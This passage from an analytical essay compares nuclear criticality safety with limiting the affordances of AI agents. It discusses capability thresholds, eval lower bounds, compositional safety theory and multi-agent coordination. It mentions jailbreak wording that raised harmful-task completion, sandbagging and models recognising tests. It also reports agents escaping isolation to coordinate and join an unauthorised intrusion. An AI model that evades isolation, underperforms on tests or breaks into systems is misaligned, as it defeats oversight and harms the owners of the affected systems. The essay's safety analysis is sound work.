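| Threshold | What puts a system over it |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | It could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use them. |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | It could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. |
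| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or automation is dramatically accelerating AI progress. |

The threshold for high-stakes settings is the most relevant to affordances because a company could move a system above it by giving the system more access, or back below it by removing that access, without changing the model.

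The policy doesn't list in advance the tests for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it has no rule on whether tests must include tools. Anthropic stopped using prespecified tests in October 2024 because the most accurate tests changed too often. It asked instead for a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, and for testing efforts to match those expected of adversaries.

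The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in scaling, meant to leave room between the models it had tested and a threshold. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. The company dropped the figure in 2024 and asked for informal estimates instead, because the science of testing was not "mature enough" to support a precise buffer.

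Google DeepMind's framework also uses thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels.

### A threshold that experts cannot agree on

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most precisely defined. It requires progress to accelerate until at least two years of ordinary progress happen in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improved threefold in an ordinary year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a year of doubled progress would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Automation must also plausibly account for much of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

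Even with this definition, it has been hard to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the line. The company announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document from the day before had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". He notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of research. Acting on an expected crossing gives the company some of the protection of a margin.

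The evaluation organisation METR, which had access to Anthropic's private data, also cast doubt on the date of the crossing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

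Criticality engineers rarely face this problem. They may argue about the third decimal place of k or about which conditions are credible, but they know what it would mean for k to exceed 1.

### What tools and scaffolding do to a test score

Tools can change a model's score without any change to the model. In OpenAI's tests, o3 with browsing correctly answered 95.4% of the questions in SimpleQA and 96.6% of those in PersonQA, two sets of factual questions. Both scores were higher than those OpenAI had published earlier for o3, and OpenAI attributes the difference to the lack of browsing in the earlier tests. The improvement is unsurprising for questions with answers on the web, but it shows that a test of a model's own knowledge may reveal little about a product with a browser.

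More tools don't always produce a higher score. ChatGPT agent is in the same family as o3 and has more tools, but it scored only 91.4% on SimpleQA. OpenAI's staff found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the answer key, so better work may have lowered its score in those cases.

According to the same system card, ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant or malicious instructions on web pages in 99.5% of cases with a text browser and in 95% with a visual browser. The failure rate was therefore ten times higher with the visual browser, but the text browser was tested on synthetic examples and the visual browser on problems that human testers had found. These harder examples might account for the entire difference.

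Test results also depend on how a request is worded and how much text the model is working with. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 tests of agent safety. In one of them, AgentHarm, GPT-4o with tools completed 48–55% of harmful tasks when asked plainly. Changing only the prompt, by using standard wording designed to get past refusals, raised this to 73%. The survey also cites a 2026 study in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30–70% once the text they were working with exceeded 100,000 tokens (word fragments). An agent with a long task or a large memory could easily reach that length, so a test with short prompts may not represent how it behaves later.

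These results support testing agents with their real affordances, but they are a poor guide to how much a particular tool will add to a dangerous capability, because the o3 comparison concerns factual recall and the AgentHarm figures mix ability with willingness.

For one simple kind of scaffolding, the effect can be calculated. In best-of-N sampling, the software runs a model N times and keeps the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

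1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.05 and N = 20, this is about 64%. A system built on a model that fails 19 times out of 20 will therefore usually succeed, provided the software can detect a success. On tasks where the model makes the same mistake every time, the attempts are not independent and the gain is much smaller. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked best-of-N and step-by-step reasoning prompts, although it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

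Choosing a different test can also change which model looks safest. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the tests and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is no better than chance. The four tests cover three kinds of risk, so a model could really handle one kind well and another badly. Even so, if someone uses a single test to choose a safe model, their choice depends heavily on which test they use.

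### Why a test result is only a lower bound

Passing a test shows that a system can do a task, but a system that fails may still be able to do it with a better prompt, a different tool or more time. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound, and notes that longer runs or other scaffolding could bring out behaviour that its testers didn't see.

A system's score can depend on how testers prompt and equip it. Testers try a few ways of doing this and report the best score. The best score across all possible ways is at least that high and may be much higher, but the test results don't show by how much.

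Statistical error bars don't close this gap. OpenAI calculates its error bars by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts, and it warns that the bars can be too narrow when success rates are near 0 or 100%. If a model fails a problem in all ten attempts, every resample also contains ten failures, so the error bar runs from 0 to 0. But a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. More attempts would fix this, but they wouldn't reveal what the model could do with a tool that nobody tried.

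A browsing agent may score too high on a test by finding the answers online, without having the reasoning ability the test was meant to measure. The high score is still some cause for concern when choosing affordances, because a system that can look up a harmful answer can supply it. But the agent may be unable to solve new problems, so its score reflects only what it did on that test and isn't a lower bound on its ability to solve others.

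A calculated k can also be wrong in either direction, but engineers can estimate its error by checking their calculations against experiments with a known k. Testers of AI models have no models whose full abilities are known in advance, so they can't calculate the bias of their tests. Without that estimate, they have no sound way to decide whether a margin is big enough.

Unlike uranium, which behaves the same way in an experiment as in a plant, models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. OpenAI's framework update lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as a research focus. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

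Low scores were more reassuring when models were weaker, because a system that fails the easy steps of a task is unlikely to complete the whole task if given one more tool. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

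### Can a chosen limit replace k = 1?

One could object that the comparison with criticality fails at this first step because AI harm has no sharp threshold. The physics changes at k = 1, but nothing similar happens when a model's help to a novice becomes "significant". Anthropic's thresholds rely on words such as "significantly", "moderate" and "extensive", which reasonable people will apply differently.

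The harm an AI system can do also depends on other people's defences and on what other systems are available. k depends on surroundings too, since a wall or a nearby vessel can raise it, but a plant controls its own floor. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the overall risk depends on several developers. Its threshold for new types of weapons depends on which experts a team would otherwise need, and it suggests judging this against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without some fixed baseline, a model could drop below the threshold simply because its competitors had improved.

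Anthropic also had to clarify the definition of its research threshold in April 2026 and change it in July, partly to specify that steady progress would not count if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Another criticism, made in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), is that AI developers set their own risk thresholds, whereas elected representatives, regulators and experts set those for nuclear power. The paper cites the engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which risks are acceptable. The paper is mainly about military AI and is harsh about the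 industry's motives, but the question of who should have the authority to decide applies to any limit that somebody has to choose.

Starr's figure also supports the other side, because it too was a choice. He could not have worked out from physics how many deaths were acceptable. Even for the criticality rule, regulators chose to forbid every accidental chain reaction, including harmless ones. They picked an event that comes before the harm and that everyone can recognise.

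The same can be done for some AI agents. In the surprise party example, the forbidden event is a message about the party reaching the guest of honour. Anyone can check whether this has happened without estimating how disappointed people would be. An office could forbid payments above a certain sum or the deletion of its only copy of a file. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, since a payment just under the sum is hardly safer than one just over it. But they are clear enough for staff to work backwards from the forbidden event and identify what would have to change before it could happen.

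I'd expect the objection to be—

at least for limits like these—much weaker than it is for broad capability thresholds, where even experts with access to private data can't agree whether a company has crossed the line.

Below k = 1 every chain reaction dies out by itself, but nothing comparable stops an agent that is one step short of a chosen limit, such as a forbidden payment. The limit also covers only the event that somebody thought to name. If the assistant tells a colleague about the party and the colleague tells the guest of honour, the secret is out even though the assistant sent no forbidden message.

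Double contingency may therefore transfer to AI agents more easily than the margin of subcriticality, because it requires people to count the changes that separate a system from an accident, not to measure its distance from one. But to count them, people have to know that the system is still safe after the first change. Engineers at a nuclear plant can calculate this, while the operator of an agent often has only a test result, which is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

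## Working out what harmless affordances can do together

An operator who can't measure how close an agent is to a forbidden outcome can still try to work out which combinations of affordances would lead there. Checking by hand is feasible only for small combinations. An agent with 20 affordances has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 possible sets of any size. At a minute each, one person could check the pairs in about three hours and the triples in 19 hours, but checking every set would take more than eight years of full-time work.

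A computer can search much faster if someone first writes down what each combination makes possible. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) sets out a way to do this for AI agents. Cosimo Spera works at Minerva CQ, a Californian company, and the paper mentions a provisional patent on the method. Several of the paper's secondary theorems are wrong, but the basic framework is simple and sound.

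### Capabilities, rules and closure

Spera draws each capability of a system as a point. A point can stand for a tool, a model, a software service or a task that a person helps with, so the points cover most affordances and the results they produce. Rules of the form "a system with A and B can also get C" connect the points.

Spera uses a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several points, to show that C needs A and B together. An ordinary diagram of arrows can show that A leads to C, but it needs an artificial point meaning "A and B" to show that C depends on both.

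The closure of a set of capabilities is everything a system can reach from that set. A program computes it by finding rules whose inputs are all present, adding their outputs, and repeating until nothing new appears. The program never removes a capability, so it stops after at most as many rounds as there are capabilities.

Spera's example is an agent that books a trip to Paris. It has 12 capabilities and eight rules:

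| What the agent needs | What it gains |
|---|---|
| Request parsing | Flight search, hotel search, visa check |
| User profile, flight search, hotel search | Price optimisation |
| Price optimisation, visa check | Flight booking |
| Price optimisation | Hotel booking |
| Flight booking, hotel booking | Itinerary |
| Flight booking | Travel insurance |
| Hotel booking | Local experiences |
| Flight booking, hotel booking, travel insurance | Bundle offer |

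Suppose the agent starts with request parsing and the user's profile. In the first round it gains the two searches and the visa check. These, with the profile, give it price optimisation in the second round, which leads to both bookings in the third. The fourth round adds the itinerary, the insurance and the local experiences. The fifth adds the bundle offer, giving the agent all 12 capabilities.

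If the agent starts with only request parsing, it gains the two searches and the visa check but can go no further, and if it starts with only the user's profile, it gains nothing. Someone who looked at either permission separately would have no reason to expect that the two together let the agent spend money.

### Why two safe agents can be unsafe together

Spera calls a set of capabilities safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The main theorem is that two safe sets can form an unsafe set when combined, and three capabilities are enough to prove it. Let C be forbidden, and let the only rule be that A and B together give C. An agent with only A can't use the rule, so it is safe, and so is an agent with only B. Together they have both A and B, so they reach C.

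The surprise party from earlier fits this pattern. One assistant can read the planning notes and another can write to the whole office. Neither can spoil the surprise alone, but they can if they work together.

This could not happen if every rule had a single input. Any chain of rules leading to a forbidden outcome would then start from one capability, and any agent with that capability could reach the outcome alone, so testing each affordance separately would be enough. A second paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), translates the framework into Datalog, a database query language, and notes that the same problem arises in any system with rules that need several conditions at once.

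Joint rules also produce increasing returns. In the three-capability example, giving B to an agent that has nothing adds one capability, but giving B to an agent that already has A adds two, because the agent also gets C. This refutes Spera's claimed theorem that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The mistake matters for anyone who extends permissions gradually because, as with a system approaching k = 1, the small effects of the first few additions don't show that the next one will also have a small effect.

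Checking agents one at a time can still prevent a forbidden joint outcome if the check is strict enough. If an office bars every assistant from reading the planning notes, and they have no other way to learn about the party, then no group of assistants can leak it. Nuclear plants also set limits for each container, with spacing rules to deal with interaction between containers. Spera therefore goes too far in concluding that a design relying only on component checks is incomplete "regardless of how carefully those components are designed". The theorem shows only that it isn't enough to check whether each agent could reach the forbidden outcome alone.

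### Minimal unsafe sets

Choosing such a restriction requires knowing which combinations to break up. A minimal unsafe set is a group of capabilities that together reach a forbidden outcome, but not if any one is removed. Adding capabilities never makes a closure smaller, so a system is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one minimal unsafe set. The same test works on the pooled capabilities of a group of agents.

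Suppose the travel company doesn't want its agent to book flights. Spera's rules then give five minimal unsafe sets:

- flight booking itself
- price optimisation and visa check
- price optimisation and request parsing
- request parsing and user profile
- user profile, flight search, hotel search and visa check

The last of these sets has four members, and no two or three of them are enough to book a flight. Someone who checked every pair and triple would find the other sets but miss this one. Meta's Rule of Two, which generally lets an agent have at most two of three risky properties, in effect specifies one minimal unsafe set of three in advance.

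This idea closely resembles the minimal cut set that safety engineers use in fault tree analysis. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures just sufficient to cause an accident, but Spera's sets consist of things people have given a system.

The work needed to use the framework depends heavily on the question:

| Question | Work needed |
|---|---|
| Is this set of capabilities safe? | One closure, in time roughly proportional to the total size of the rules |
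| Is this a minimal unsafe set? | One closure for the whole set, and one more for each member with that member left out |
| Which single additions would be safe? | About one closure for each capability the system lacks |
| What are all the minimal unsafe sets? | Potentially an enormous amount, because there may be so many of them |
| What is the smallest unsafe set? | No known method is fast in every case |

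Spera is mistaken on the second question, which can be answered quickly by applying the definition directly. Checking the four-member set above takes five closures, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Both papers classify the question as coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast solution. If that were right, the same check would also give a fast way to solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

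Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be hard. *Enumerating maximal consistent closed sets in closure systems* (2021), a mathematics paper about rules of this kind, gives an example in which the number of minimal sets doubles with each step up in size. Suppose a forbidden outcome needs ten ingredients, and each ingredient has its own pair of affordances, either of which can supply it. A minimal unsafe set contains one affordance from each pair, so 20 affordances give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets. According to Spera, the time needed to list the sets grows only moderately with their number, so the length of the list is the main obstacle.

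Database researchers study another form of the smallest-set problem. In *Targeted Least Cardinality Candidate Key for Relational Databases*, Nakos, Ngo and Tsourakakis look for the fewest variables that determine a chosen target under a database's rules.

An operator who only wants to approve one agent can skip these hard questions and compute one closure. The full list is useful when the operator is still deciding which affordances to withhold, or expects agents to join and leave a group.

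### What lies one step away

A closure describes what a system can do now. Double contingency also requires people to ask what happens after something changes. The closest concept in Spera's framework is the near-miss frontier, the set of capabilities that would each complete a rule whose other inputs are already present.

The travel agent starts with only request parsing and gains the two searches and the visa check. The user's profile is on the frontier because it is the only input the agent still lacks for the price optimisation rule. Price optimisation is also on the frontier because, with the visa check, it would complete the rule for flight booking. Flight booking and hotel booking are on the frontier too, because each is the sole input to another rule.

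This resembles the search for single changes that process analysis requires. But Spera wants to map what an agent may safely acquire, and the version of the frontier used for that map leaves out every addition that would reach something forbidden. If the company forbids flight booking, only hotel booking remains. The user's profile and price optimisation are left out because either one would let the agent book a flight. A criticality engineer would want to see those two, since each is a single change that leads to the accident.

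The frontier also misses additions that have no effect until a second one is made. Suppose an agent has flight search and the visa check. Adding only the user's profile or only hotel search completes no rule, so neither is on the frontier. Adding both gives the agent price optimisation, which then lets it book a flight. Spera claims to prove that every safe addition lies on the frontier, but this example contradicts that claim. The omission is serious for double contingency because an addition that seems to do nothing may be the first of the two changes that cause an accident.

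Another of Spera's measures, acquisition distance, is closer to the nuclear rule. It is the smallest number of capabilities someone would have to add for a system to reach a given outcome. As written, the definition lets the outcome itself count as an addition, so the distance can never exceed one. The measure makes sense if we exclude the outcome. For example, an agent with request parsing is then one addition away from booking a flight, and an agent with only flight search is two away.

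A distance of two or more is similar to double contingency but weaker. It counts additions whether or not they are unlikely or independent, and one software update could install both. It also leaves out changes that aren't additions, such as the failure of a mail server that was supposed to hold a message.

### How common joint rules are

Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. In 383 of them (42.6%), at least one step needed several earlier capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

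TaskBench comes with labels that show these dependencies. For ToolBench, Spera used a program to infer them, and two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand. Their agreement score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. That is good agreement between the two people, but weaker evidence of how often the program was right. Spera acknowledges that the program may systematically count too many or too few dependencies, and plans to test it on two more benchmarks labelled by other teams. The paper lists both results as pending.

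The source of the figure is also somewhat unclear. Spera's Datalog paper, published the same month, gives the same 42.6% for sessions from a telecommunications deployment with 12 capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with two public benchmarks that cover dozens of tool types.

If the figure is roughly right, joint dependencies are a normal part of useful work, and an inspector who assumed that each tool acts alone would misdescribe a large share of tasks. But the sequences were ordinary tasks with no forbidden outcomes, so they can't show how many agents have a dangerous combination of affordances.

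In a second experiment, Spera compared planning methods. On ToolBench sequences with real delays between steps, a simple workflow planner started a step before all its inputs were ready in 38.2% of the joint cases, while a planner based on the hypergraph never did. Spera points out that a theorem guarantees this result, so it only confirms that the software works as intended. The workflow planner's errors are about timing and have little to do with whether an agent could reach something harmful.

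### What the framework leaves out

The biggest practical difficulty is that someone has to know the rules in advance. This is easy for the travel agent, because its designers built the steps, but much harder for a language model that can browse the web or write and run its own code. A model that finds an online calculator gains a capability that may not be on anyone's list. When a rule is missing, the calculated closure is too small and the system looks safer than it is. Nobody can estimate how many rules are missing the way engineers can estimate the bias in a calculated k.

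Spera suggests learning the rules from records of what agents have done, but leaves open how much data this would need. The approach would help with combinations that agents use often, but would be least helpful for a dangerous combination that no agent has used yet.

The framework also treats every capability as either present or absent. Real agents succeed at a step some of the time, and a test result is only a lower bound on how often. An agent that completes each of five steps half the time will complete all five about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, and more often if it can retry. Spera mentions a version with probabilities as future work, and expects it to be harder when several steps depend on the same earlier one.

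Safeguards don't fit easily into this framework either, because Spera proves in the Datalog paper that an addition can never make a system safer. A plant can add a neutron absorber to lower k, and an office can add a mail server that holds messages to the guest of honour, but neither has a direct equivalent among Spera's capabilities. An analyst could instead treat the mail server's failure as one of the inputs to the leak, but someone would still have to decide how likely that failure is and whether it is independent of the assistant's mistake.

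### What computer security learned in the 1970s

The main theorem is deliberately minimal. Spera says that the underlying mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied combined permissions for decades. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), a classic treatment, describes a computer system as a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists rights, such as the right to read a file. Commands can change the table, and a command may require several rights at once.

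In one of the paper's examples, indirect reading, a program that has no right to read a file may still read it through a second program. This requires that the second program can read the file and that the first has an "indirect" right over the second. Neither right is enough alone, so this is a joint rule of the kind Spera describes.

Harrison and his colleagues asked whether a right could ever leak, meaning that some sequence of commands would put it in a cell that did not have it before. They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system of this kind. Their proof uses a table to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Each row stands for a piece of the machine's memory, and the rights in the table record what is stored there and what the machine is doing. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state, which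 no algorithm can predict for every machine.

This is compatible with Spera's fast closures because Spera's list of capabilities is fixed from the start. In the 1976 model, commands can create new users and files without limit, so the table can keep growing.

Harrison and colleagues showed that an algorithm can always settle the question if no command creates things, though in the worst cases it probably takes impractically long. They also found an algorithm for systems whose commands each perform a single operation, but thought such systems too restricted to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in a proof about these single-operation systems. A security textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, contrasts the general result with a specific system that Jones, Lipton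 and Snyder described in the same year. For that system, the time needed to check safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

This suggests a reason to be careful about giving AI agents affordances that create more affordances. An agent that can write new tools, start other agents or open accounts is more like the general 1976 model, while one with a fixed set of tools is more like Spera's, as long as the people analysing it know the rules. Withholding the power to create new affordances may therefore make an agent easier to analyse as well as less capable. Harrison and colleagues' result means that no single method will work for all systems, but they stressed that it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular system safe.

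Half a century of theory has not solved the problem in practice. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a programme that consulted more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. It lists limited defences against "compositional attacks in agentic systems" among the significant gaps.

### When the parts are whole agents

The pieces that combine can also be complete agents, each with its own tools and software. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that AGI may first appear as a large "patchwork" of less capable agents that pass work to one another, and they consider what would happen if it did.

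They illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts the figures, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. A then combines the results. None of the four could produce the report alone. In Spera's terms, the report follows from a joint rule whose inputs include A's ability to coordinate the others.

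The argument for a patchwork is partly economic. The most capable models are expensive, so businesses will often prefer cheap specialists that are good enough. Common standards for communication between agents make it easier to combine them. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could build up slowly this way, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the software or agent that assigns the tasks. The network might also hire people for narrow jobs it can't do itself.

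A patchwork AGI might go unrecognised for a while, because no single system would have passed a test for it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve a wide range of tasks that no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information.

They describe future networks and offer no evidence that one is close to this point. Part of their case rests on the weaknesses of individual models in 2025, when most could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. Individual models have improved a great deal since then, and the more one model can do alone, the less reason there is to expect general ability to appear first in a group.

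### A threshold for coordination

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how better coordination alone could transform a group. In the model, agents from a large population meet in pairs, and each chooses to go ahead or defer. If both go ahead, they interfere with each other and each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If one goes ahead and the other defers, they get 6 and 2, an average of 4. Without a way to decide who does which, agents that choose at random in the stable proportion average only 2.5.

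The agents can do better if they develop roles. In the model, each agent carries a record of how it has acted before, and its partner sees a noisy version of that record. The agent whose record shows more going ahead tends to go ahead again, which strengthens the difference between them. Meanwhile, old behaviour gradually fades from the records. Whether roles emerge depends on the balance between strengthening and fading, which Puelma Touzel calls the loop gain:

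loop gain = persistence of records × ability of agents × clarity of signals × strength of the role convention

Small differences between agents fade when the loop gain is below 1, but above 1 they grow until the population splits into stable roles. The loop gain closely resembles k, the neutron multiplication factor. As the loop gain rises toward 1, the spread of the agents' records grows in proportion to 1/(1 − loop gain), just as the total number of neutrons grows as 1/(1 − k).

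The clarity of signals depends partly on how the platform pairs agents. Pairing top-ranked agents with bottom-ranked ones, instead of pairing at random, doubles the loop gain. A population with a loop gain of 0.6 would jump to 1.2 and cross the threshold. The agents themselves would not have changed, so testing them individually would not detect this.

In the model, agents that read the signals too poorly never develop roles, however well the platform pairs them. Puelma Touzel also finds that someone with access to the agents' records could estimate the loop gain before the threshold is reached, if conditions change slowly enough. The company running the platform controls that access and may have little incentive to grant it.

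The threshold comes from the model's equations, and Puelma Touzel has not tested it on real AI agents. Dividing up roles is also harmless in itself. The model describes how a group might start to work as a unit, but not what the group could then do.

### Evidence that coordination is still difficult

Real groups of agents often coordinate badly. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economics paper from Google DeepMind, collects some of the evidence. Cemri and colleagues (2025) found failure rates between 41% and 87% in systems of several language models, because the agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work, or failed to check results properly. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on tasks whose steps had to be done in order, and that uncoordinated groups amplified early errors up to 17 times.

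More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that agents trained to work together easily end up working separately. He attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what single agents can do over long periods. If he is right, the most capable systems don't currently come from a patchwork.

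Imas and colleagues also have a model that separates skill from coordination. In their example, better skills raise the output of each worker without changing the best size for a firm. Better coordination increases that size:

best size = 1.75/(1 − coordination) − 1

At a coordination score of 0.75 the best firm size is six workers, and at 0.96 it is about 43. At 1 there is no upper limit, because larger firms always produce more per worker. The formula is admittedly somewhat ad hoc, so the exact threshold shouldn't be taken as a prediction. But the example shows how a group of AI agents might stay small and manageable through years of improving test scores, then grow quickly once coordination improved.

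Poor coordination on assigned work is limited reassurance, because agents may still coordinate on something else. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the testers were grading them. About 700 of the agents then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had given the agents a messaging tool, so a list of their intended affordances would not have included one.

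## Judging which changes are credible and which are unlikely

A list of dangerous combinations shows how an accident could happen, but people still have to judge which of the changes could realistically occur. Under double contingency, they judge separately whether each change is credible and whether it is unlikely. If a change is credible, the process must stay subcritical when it happens. If it is also unlikely, staff may count it as one of the two changes that must occur before an accident is possible.

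Suppose one tank leaks once in a plant's lifetime and another leaks every month. Both leaks are credible, so the plant has to be safe after either, but only the rare leak counts as a contingency.

### How nuclear analysts sort possible changes

Analysts start by listing the ways a process could depart from normal, including equipment failures, mistakes by staff and outside events such as floods. Draft guidance from the NRC lets them choose their own method, as long as it is systematic enough to find the full range of credible conditions. They then sort the entries:

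| Category | How analysts recognise it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal condition | The design allows for it, and it can occur with every safeguard working. | The process must be subcritical, and the condition can't count as a contingency. |
| Credible abnormal condition | Nobody plans for it as a regular event, but it could really happen. | The process must still be subcritical. |
| Unlikely change | Staff expect it rarely or never in the lifetime of the plant. | It may count as one of the two contingencies. |
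| Event that is not credible | It meets one of three tests for leaving an event out. | Analysts need not design for it. |

An outside event is not credible if a conservative estimate says it would happen less than once in a million years. A deviation in the process is not credible if the laws of physics rule it out or make it extremely unlikely. Analysts may also leave out a long sequence of unlikely human errors, but only if people would have "no reason or motive" to commit them.

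NRC staff want objective evidence that a change is unlikely, such as a large margin or a design that makes mistakes difficult. They would accept a glovebox where two people check every addition and an accident would take ten times the permitted mass, but not one where the permitted mass is almost enough to go critical. They would also reject a safeguard that depends on an operator judging a colour change or finding a tank "essentially empty".

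Another of their rejected examples is a pump that staff expect to break down before too much uranium collects in its oil, although nobody has ever seen one fail that way. In a similar case at the Siberian Chemical Combine in 1961, uranium collected in the oil of a vacuum pump and went critical.

### Why the standard does not define its terms

ANSI/ANS-8.1 doesn't require analysts to calculate probabilities. An appendix quoted by ANS leaves the meaning of "credible" to criticality staff, operations supervisors and other professionals who know the process, and says their answers will differ between processes and sites. It also advises plants to spend about as much on controlling criticality as on other hazards with similar consequences.

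Douglas Bowen chaired the committee responsible for these standards. In his slides *The Importance of Formality of Operations for Nuclear Criticality Safety* (2020), he explained that the working group considered defining "credible" and "unlikely" but decided that managers, criticality staff and the regulator should agree on the meanings at each site. He thought dictionary definitions were adequate and that what the words cover in practice depends on how well people run the site.

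Bowen gives the example of a site where staff break criticality rules more often in 2010 than they did in 2008. Some events that analysts dismissed in 2008 may have become credible by 2010, even if nobody changed the equipment. He recommends tracking deviations from procedure to catch this drift.

Numerical probabilities would be easier to check than professional judgment, but cases like the hidden solvent at Windscale show how hard they are to calculate. Professional judgment is less reliable where discipline is slipping, because the people who must notice the decline are often those whose own standards have dropped.

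### The dispute over what counts as a contingency

The NRC and the uranium industry have argued about how to apply these words since at least the 1990s. Inspectors found that the gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium, were counting "unlikely events" as contingencies without any specific controls to make them unlikely. According to the NRC's *NMSS-0021*, staff at the Portsmouth, Ohio, plant had classed the failure of a bank of evaporators as an unlikely event even though the evaporators had a history of failing.

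The NRC argued that few events are unlikely in themselves, apart from external ones such as earthquakes and floods. Most are unlikely only because of particular equipment and working practices. If nobody identifies those features, nobody will know to maintain them, and someone may remove one without realising it mattered. When the plants' operator consulted the American National Standards Institute, the institute sided with the NRC. The NRC considered the problem isolated and of low safety significance, and dropped it after introducing regulations that required more systematic analysis.

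The plants had some support in the rule's wording, which refers to unlikely changes in process conditions and never mentions controls. In December 2009 the American Nuclear Society's standards committee published a clarification that the rule applies only to changes in process conditions, not to controls or their failure.

Critics in the standards community then accused the NRC of confusing two controls with two contingencies. One of the NRC's examples of an acceptable design is a wide tank filled with neutron-absorbing rings, which are effective only up to a certain concentration of uranium. A detector closes a valve if the concentration gets too high. The critics see two controls but only one contingency, because a rise in concentration would be enough by itself to cause an accident. In their view, many past accidents happened in processes with plenty of controls, all guarding against a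 single change.

This criticism oversimplifies the NRC's draft, which doesn't equate two controls with two contingencies. The NRC prefers designs that rely on two different physical conditions, but allows two controls on the same condition if no credible event could defeat both.

Much of the dispute disappears once we separate what to count from how to show that it is unlikely. The 2009 clarification concerns what to count, and the critics' reading of it is better. The Portsmouth case concerns evidence, and the NRC's argument is stronger there because a claim that a failure is unlikely needs support. A careful analyst would name two changes in conditions and then identify the safeguards that make each one unlikely. Disagreement remains over processes like the ring-filled tank, where safety depends on one condition.

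US law also requires credible high-consequence events, such as a worker receiving a dose of more than 100 rem, to be "highly unlikely" unless the plant limits their effects. During the rulemaking, industry representatives asked the NRC not to put criticality accidents in this category or attach numerical likelihoods to double contingency. The NRC responded with a separate requirement that processes stay subcritical.

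NRC staff still believed that "highly unlikely" applied. They reasoned that no likelihood is ever zero, so some standard has to define how small is small enough. But they conceded that a literal reading of the final rule doesn't support the single requirement for criticality they intended. They also warned that "unlikely" has a different meaning in the double contingency rule than in the regulation on less serious accidents. Anyone who uses the word in a limit for AI agents would do well to state the frequency they mean.

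### The accident at Tokai-mura

The most recent process accident happened on 30 September 1999 at a small plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, run by the fuel company JCO. JCO and its regulator had both decided that an accident was not credible.

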